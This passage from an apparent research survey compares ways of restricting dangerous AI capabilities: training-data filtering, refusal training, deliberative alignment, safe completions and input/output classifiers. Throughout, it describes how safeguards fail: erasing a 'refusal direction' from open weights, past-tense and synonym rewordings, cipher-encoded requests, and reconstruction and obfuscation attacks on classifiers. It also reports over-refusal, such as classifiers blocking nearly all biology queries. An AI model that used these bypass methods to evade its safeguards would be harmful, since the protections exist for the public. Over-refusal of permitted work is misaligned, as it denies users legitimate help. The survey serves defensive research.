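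Filtering usually outperforms unlearning in these comparisons. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning as reversing RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of a subject. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered, which made it slightly more resistant than filtering alone did.

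Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's study eventually failed. Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens were only 0.01% of the model's training data. An attacker who already has suitable texts could easily train on that many tokens, so the 20-fold advantage over filtering is more useful for comparing methods than for measuring protection. These experiments also used models far smaller than current frontier systems. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that much more capable models could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

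### The operational target is a topic label

The stated target in this work is usually a capability or the knowledge behind it, but in practice developers remove or isolate text with a certain label.

| Study | Stated target | What picks out the text |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Knowledge related to biological weapons | At least two terms from a list, sometimes followed by a classifier |
| Chen and colleagues | Harmful information about weapons of mass destruction | A classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples |
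| Rathi and Radford | Medical capabilities | A classifier that labels tokens as medical |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology knowledge | Wikipedia's automatic topic label for each article |
| Roland and colleagues | Four dual-use capabilities | The archive, subject category or programming language of each text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical knowledge | A classifier that ranks documents by medical content |

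Such labels can cover too much. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so filtering could remove a page about a birth defect and a vaccine that might prevent it. Labeling texts by source can also mislead, because papers from one archive share a format as well as a subject. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by including general scientific papers in the core training data and processing them the same way.

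Labels can also miss text that should be filtered out. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would remove whatever improves medical capabilities. They mention GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Similarly, a text might help a model with a dangerous task without being about that subject. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each piece of training text contributes to a capability and filtering on that basis, but they did not try it.

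Filtering training data by topic suits capabilities that depend on specialised facts. It works less well when the missing facts are easy to supply, as the tests with abstracts in the prompt showed, and against toxic language, which requires no specialised knowledge. A filter can remove the virology needed to plan an experiment, but not the general skill of planning, which a model can learn from texts on cookery and engineering.

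### What developers say they filter

Developers have published little about how they filter training data for commercial models. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering out harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they identified it, how much there was, or how they checked the result. Early in 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell whether these filters resemble those in the published experiments.

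Developers have been clearer about removable modules. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says that none of its production models use GRAM and that it isn't sure they ever will. The consultancy AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, is more optimistic. The *GRAM momentum edition* of its newsletter reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since named the research as a promising way to make models with published weights safer.

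## Targeting requests and responses: refusal training and safe completions

Filtering and unlearning remove knowledge from a model for every user. Removing virology, for example, withholds it from vaccine researchers as well as from people planning attacks. Training the model's behaviour leaves the knowledge in place, so its responses can depend on who is asking, why, and how much detail they want.

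These differences can determine whether an answer does harm. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars may be a worried owner, a novelist or a thief. A general overview would help the owner and the novelist but be of little use to the thief, while step-by-step instructions would mostly help the thief. Both answers draw on the same knowledge, so developers can't block the instructions and keep the overview by deleting that knowledge from the model. Many requests in biology and cybersecurity are also dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

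### Refusal training and the user's intent

Refusal training usually has two stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on requests paired with ideal answers, which are helpful replies to acceptable requests and polite refusals of the rest. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, an answer scores 1 if it correctly complies or refuses, and 0 otherwise.

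Developers therefore need a rule for which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's former rule for illegal behaviour. The model was to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. The stated aim was to prevent harmful help, but the model decided whether to refuse based on the intent it inferred from the prompt.

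Rewording a request can change its apparent intent without changing what the user would learn from an answer. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same technical information, but the second sounded slightly more malicious. o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. One selected pair can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a rule based on apparent intent can let through the information it was meant to withhold.

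Prompts often leave the user's purpose unstated, so the model has to guess. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after further, harmless training on mathematics or programming, models sometimes justified answering a harmful request by making up innocent assumptions about the user or the situation in their reasoning.

According to *Leveraging reasoning with guidelines to elicit and utilize knowledge*, models trained on direct refusals rely on superficial shortcuts, even though they know enough about safety to handle unfamiliar attacks. The paper also found that models generalised better when they learned to reason from guidelines before answering.

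### Deliberative alignment: reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI adopted a method of this kind for o1 and its successors, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that earlier methods used written safety rules only to label training examples, so models had to work out the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy:

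1. Developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and it writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor examples.
4. Developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. It has to learn to recall the policy and apply it unaided.
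5. In reinforcement learning, the judge from step 3 scores the model's answers.

Training still largely targets requests, but which requests it targets in practice now depends on a written rule as well as on examples. A model that can decode a disguised request can apply the rule to the decoded text. In OpenAI's example, a user encoded a request for help with evading the police in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded message. The model, o1, decoded it in its reasoning, recognised the trick and refused.

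OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but it gives no figures for particular languages or encodings and doesn't say whether this cipher appeared in the training data. The example shows that reasoning can uncover a disguised request, but not how reliably. o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a safeguard) and at answering harmless questions that sound unsafe.

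Learning to reason about a policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on reasoning written by other models. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so an attack's success depended partly on chance.

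Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers back to the model as it was before safety training. They ran each answer through the model from before and after this training and compared the two representations of the answer's last token. These tended to be more similar for unsafe answers. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had the least similar representations cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. These small models learned from another model's reasoning, so the results may not apply to large models that learn from their own.

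### Safe completions: the content of the answer

With GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the user's intent to the content of the answer. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe completion. The policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether a user sought advice or instructions. It now prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which means answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, ideas and the disclosure of sensitive data can all count. A broad overview of well-known methods of car theft is acceptable, but highly actionable instructions aren't.

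Training again begins with examples of reasoning about the policy, as in deliberative alignment. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer then receives a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy has *s* = 0, and a borderline one falls somewhere in between. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's interests in another way, for example with a well-explained refusal and a lawful alternative.

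Here is how the reward might work for two requests about car theft, with invented scores:

| Request | Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do thieves steal cars? | Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | Broad overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The same question from a user who plans to steal a neighbour's car | Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
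| | Broad overview | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| | Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The overview is the best answer to the first request but a poor one to the second, because the policy still requires a refusal when a user clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. The main change is that a harmless-sounding prompt no longer entitles the user to every detail.

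Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. Adding them would give a fully helpful but completely unsafe answer the same reward as a fully safe but useless one. Even with multiplication, helpfulness can outweigh a smaller loss of safety. A borderline answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 would earn 0.54, slightly more than the best refusal in the table. Whether training favors such answers over refusals therefore depends largely on how strictly the safety model scores them.

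### Safe completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. The first used two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and general post-training, which differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two differ in many other ways, including general ability, so safe completions may not account for the whole difference between them.

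The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and about two thirds concerned illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious and judged whether each answer complied with the policy. It also rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the matched comparison, safe completions made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where judgements about intent are least reliable. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts overall, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

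In the matched comparison, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Part of the larger increase comes from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. A model can therefore score higher by adding advice or alternatives to its refusals, without giving malicious users any of what they asked for.

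Three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They used their own judgement of what was safe, so this check didn't depend on OpenAI's policy or its automatic graders.

| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
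| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together.

Safe completions may also make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the matched models were equally safe, but the one trained to give safe completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. A separate grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail will presumably reveal less even when it misjudges a request.

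Together, these results make a good case for judging answers as well as requests, at least in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the prompts came from everyday traffic and were not designed to exploit the new policy.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether a model adjusts its help consistently as the apparent purpose of a task changes, using benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Models that looked safe on average were often inconsistent across these versions, and some changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. Some failed to recognise that a prompt called for a restricted answer, while others recognised it but didn't keep to the restrictions as they wrote. Some abstract answers were still unsafe, so leaving out detail isn't always enough to make an answer safe.

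### The refusal direction

Refusal training covers many subjects, from weapons to defamation, and one might expect a model to learn a separate response to each. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found something much simpler in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other:

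*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless).

This produces one candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

Erasing this direction from a model's activity largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

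Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by changing the weights, with little effect on other abilities. Qwen 7B went from answering 7% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests to answering 79%. Llama-2 7B went from zero to 23% with the developer's default instructions, and the edited model answered 80% without them. The edit required no examples of harmful answers, so anyone who can download a model's weights can remove this safeguard with few resources.

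The finding suggests that, in practice, refusal training targets whatever produces enough activity along this direction. Developers may have written separate rules for weapons, fraud and hate speech, but the model largely applies them through this one shared mechanism. If a request doesn't activate the direction enough, the model can still draw on the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues found evidence of this in one type of attack, which suppresses the refusal direction by adding an optimised string of text to the request.

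The original calculation doesn't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. *HARC* (2026) measured the two separately in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that their directions diverge in certain layers. It suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the model still registers the request as harmful. If so, the link between recognition and refusal is weak, and training on more examples of harmful requests may not strengthen it.

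A single direction also doesn't fully explain refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including harmful requests, requests too vague to answer, and requests for things the model couldn't do. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety.

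Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they phrased the refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, alongside more specialised features that shape the style. This modifies the original claim, but an attacker can still disable safety refusals by erasing one direction.

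Researchers have also begun to use the refusal direction to produce safe completions without retraining a model. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calculates this direction by comparing harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Using only harmful prompts reduces the confusion between harm and refusal. For each new request, the method averages the cosine similarity between the model's representation and the refusal direction over all layers. If the average is above zero, it steers the model's activations towards refusal at first, then increasingly towards an explanation and a safe alternative.

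On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this produced more constructive answers to harmful requests and preserved performance on harmless ones. In practice, however, the method still targets the refusal signal, so a harmful request with an average of zero or below gets the model's usual answer.

OpenAI has also experimented with targeting traits, which are broader than any single request or answer. In a post on its alignment blog, it describes using reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic conversations. It reports that seemingly unrelated behaviour also improved, and that it became harder to make the models behave harmfully through adversarial prompts or fine-tuning. Traits have even vaguer boundaries than concepts, so developers who target them depend heavily on how the model generalises from their examples.

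## Targeting categories of content: input and output classifiers

With refusal training, the model that an attacker tries to manipulate is also the model that has to refuse. A classifier is a separate program that blocks anything in a forbidden category, such as help with chemical weapons. An attacker who persuades the main model to give a harmful answer still has to get that answer past the classifier.

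An output classifier evaluates the model's answer, which is the text that would cause harm. Safe-completion training teaches a model to restrict its own answers on similar grounds, but a separate classifier can still catch a harmful answer when that training fails.

Like refusal training, a classifier leaves the main model's knowledge intact, so a developer can offer the same model with different restrictions to different users. Anthropic, for example, offers its strongest model to the public as Claude Fable and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 states that the two have the same weights.

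Developers can also replace a classifier quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and didn't require retraining Fable itself.

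### From a written list to training examples

Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, which here means a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. This constitution forbids conversations about acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled agents, and permits high-school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of fireworks. It also lists bomb-making and phishing as harmless, because this classifier is meant to stop only chemical weapons.

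The developers turn the list into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The developers multiply the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them into other languages, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, or doing several of these at once.
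4. A model that has read descriptions of known attacks invents new ones.
5. The developers add a large pool of harmless text and fine-tune a language model to tell the two kinds apart.

The list is the stated target, but what the system blocks in practice depends on the generated examples and on how suspicious a text must look to be blocked. The paraphrases and translations are meant to stop the classifier from learning particular English phrases, and robustness generally improved as Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of variation. The permitted categories keep the classifier from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

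### Scoring an answer as it appears

Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so an output classifier has to assess the answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.72, the answer stops at the fourth token, even if the estimate would have fallen to 0.40 after the fifth.

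In training, let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *p*ₜ be the estimate after *t* tokens. The loss is

*L* = *λL*(next token) + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is small when *p*ₜ is close to *y*. The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text, and *λ* sets its weight. If *s*ₜ is the classifier's raw score at token *t*, between 0 and 1, then

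*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*s*ₜ + *ω* max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

The number *ω* rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. By the end, *p*ₜ is the highest score so far, so the fifth estimate in the example would be 0.72 instead of 0.40. This matches real use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the weights.

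A classifier can correctly flag an answer as harmful but stop it too late. In a test on 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found that in 1.17% of cases, harmful information appeared before the classifier stopped the answer.

### The first results

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype classifier system, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours red-teaming the prototype, or attacking it to find weaknesses. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

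Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial success may not help an attacker much. It assumes that each step of a weapons project succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best red-teamer might get full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, which gives an average success rate of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step. Over ten steps, the chance of success is 0.77¹⁰, or 7%, compared with 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, with full detail for every step. The model treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, so it probably overstates the protection.

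A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked over 95% of a set of chemical-weapons attacks that included unfamiliar techniques, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A fixed set of attacks is easier to withstand than people who adapt their attacks, so the blocking rate doesn't show that the later version was as robust as the prototype.

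### Judging the whole exchange

The original system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and the second never received the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that exploited this. In reconstruction attacks, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and the main model puts them together. In obfuscation attacks, the main model disguises its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with everyday words, so a classifier that receives only the answer may not detect the harm.

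These disguises also make the main model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

They therefore classified the prompt and answer together as one exchange, instead of classifying each message separately. An exchange classifier first evaluates the prompt, then keeps evaluating the answer in that context as the main model writes it. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

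Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The rate per query fell by about half, but the counts are very small. If both systems were equally robust and the 15 discoveries were spread randomly across all the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The case for judging whole exchanges depends at least as much on how the attacks work as on these counts.

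### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes computation. In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, as they are with the keyword lists that developers use to pre-screen training data. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology, except that its first stage only checks whether the text is about biology.

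Anthropic's first cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage and reduced the compute needed for exchange classification by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient large classifier would have reduced it threefold by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two. The small first-stage classifier still had to process all traffic and accounted for 77% of the remaining compute.

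Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the activity that the main model produces anyway. If *a*ₜ is the list of activation values from all layers at token *t*, the probe computes

*z*ₜ = *w*·*a*ₜ + *b*,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A higher *z*ₜ means more suspicion. For a model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights.

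Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one turns dangerous. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead average *z*ₜ over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ), where *z̄*ₜ is that average. A position with an average of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −4. Low scores on the opening therefore add almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange later turns dangerous, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping an answer.

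The probe did nearly as well as the larger separate classifier on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, and the two made different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system then decides whether to block those exchanges using a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
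|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Compute use clearly fell. The evidence on robustness is weaker, since red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, when at the exchange classifier's rate they would have found only about two. They found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had found none for the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

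### What a small false-alarm rate means

The headline flag rates for the 2025 and 2026 systems are 0.38% and 0.05%, which would stop 3,800 and 500 exchanges per million, but these rates aren't directly comparable. The 2025 figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, or 730 exchanges per million, which is a fairer comparison with the 2026 system's 500. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier it replaced.

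Even if a classifier flags only 500 exchanges per million, most of those flags are probably false. If 20 of the million exchanges concerned weapons and the classifier caught them all, the other 480 flags, or 96%, would be false.

The average also doesn't show who those users are. If all 500 flags fell among 10,000 questions about biology, the system would block one biology question in 20 and no questions about anything else. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

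### How Anthropic uses classifiers now

Fable 5 has a two-stage system of this kind. SC Media reported that the first stage screens the model's internal activity and the second uses a classifier. The system sends blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less.

Anthropic used that cushion to block far more than it considers dangerous. It calls the extra blocked content a safety margin, in effect deliberately making the classifier's operational target wider than the stated one. A minor jailbreak then unlocks only harmless content that the classifier should ideally have allowed. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier widened the target again, blocking more routine coding and debugging.

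The written list strongly affects what a classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. After that, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional drug development. Developing the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, meant isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with similar work might look much like a request about poisons.

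Later versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's September system card reports that Fable 5.1 triggers fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong safeguards for the public and an application process for organisations that need fewer.

### Limits of a separate judge

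Someone has to define the categories a classifier looks for, and a harm that nobody listed will pass unless another safeguard stops it. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, sorted into four groups that range from prohibited (such as ransomware) to benign (such as debugging). The groups in between include work such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, where authorisation distinguishes a professional from a criminal. The text of an exchange may not show whether the user is authorised, so even a very good classifier may be unable to tell the two apart.

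What some entries on the list cover also changes over time. Anthropic wanted to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, fewer vulnerabilities fit that description, and a classifier trained on examples generated from it a year earlier would learn an outdated boundary.

To save money, developers tend to use classifiers that are weaker than the models they protect. Anthropic used versions of its small model, Haiku, to protect the larger Sonnet and Opus. The stronger model may understand a disguised request that the classifier can't decode. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. Probes reduce this problem because they use the stronger model's own internal activity, but a linear probe can only detect what that activity encodes in a simple form. An exchange classifier also checks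 only one conversation at a time, so it can miss a task that a user splits across several.

Finally, a classifier offers no protection once other people have the model's weights, so a leak of Fable's weights would also be a leak of Mythos.

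## Whether interventions hold when requests are reworded

Rewording a request in the same language is the mildest of the four tests, since the information requested stays the same. String filters often fail it because they target wording. Refusal training and unlearning have broader stated targets, so they should treat a request the same way however the user phrases it. They often don't, either because developers chose too narrow a target or because they chose a suitable target but represented it with too few kinds of example.

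### Requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) describes a well-known failure of refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request on several chat models and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers unsafe.

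| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |

A single past-tense rewording succeeded for 57% of requests to GPT-4o, so the number of tries doesn't explain the increase, at least for that model. The success rates over all tries depend on the judge. They fell to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Llama-3 70B judged the answers. Some of o1-preview's answers were also less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

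Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that past-tense requests differ from the examples used in refusal training. They also suggest that models may treat questions about history as more benign, which would explain why the future tense worked less well. If so, the rewording changes a request's apparent purpose as well as its grammar, much as a slightly more malicious tone did in OpenAI's pair of prompts for o3.

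Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in various amounts of ordinary conversation, then tested the model on the other 50 requests and on harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
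|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning the model on refusals of past-tense requests protected it against requests that weren't in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the original refusal examples were too uniform. But the model also refused many more harmless requests, so it may partly have learned to refuse more often in general. Fine-tuning another copy on the same number of present-tense refusals would show how much of the improvement came from the tense.

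### Single words and small variations

Newer models still react to individual words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion weights, including five from the Qwen3.5 family. When they added an unrelated but harmful-sounding word to the end of prompts that all the models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. When they replaced one influential word with a synonym in harmless prompts that the models had refused, refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word with little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points.

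Choosing synonyms in a similar way also made the models answer harmful prompts more often. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether a model refused, so their results don't show how much harmful detail the additional answers contained. Still, the results suggest that refusal training partly targets vocabulary, although its stated target is harmful requests.

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured how stable refusals are in two older closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. He started with about 65 requests for malicious software or related text that each model refused, and made 25 variations of each, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.4% of the variations and GPT-4.1 with 5.3%. What the user asked for mattered more than the kind of variation. The models complied with 16% and 24% of the variations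 that asked for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, but with none that asked for working malware.

Some of these variations asked for less detail or a more abstract answer, so they changed the scope of the request as well as its wording. Partial compliance with those may be reasonable, and the figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A user who gets a refusal can simply try again. If each rewording succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* rewordings succeeds is

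*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model refuses each rewording of a request with 95% probability, independently of the others, a user who tries 20 rewordings has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting it to comply at least once.

But the tries are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. Suppose that one request in ten succeeds half the time and the rest never do. The average is still 5% per try, but 20 tries would succeed for only about 10% of requests. In general, if request *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is

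1 − average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ,

which is never higher than the figure calculated from the average probability.

Repeated tries can succeed on far fewer requests than they would if each try were independent. At Heverin's average rates, 25 independent tries would succeed at least once for 67% of requests to GPT-4o and 74% of those to GPT-4.1, but the actual figures were 28% and 32%. If past-tense rewordings had succeeded independently 57% of the time, three tries would have been enough for 92% of requests, but 20 tries reached only 88%.

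The independence formula therefore tends to overestimate the effect of a fixed set of rewordings. It can underestimate the success of a person who adapts each attempt to the last refusal; Heverin's variations were not adapted in this way. In either case, the average success rate per try is a poor summary for developers, who also need to know how many requests succeed at least once, and which ones.

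### Small changes that break unlearning benchmarks

Unlearning should be less sensitive to wording, because a model that has lost a fact can't state it, however the question is phrased. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ordinary English questions, without optimised attacks.

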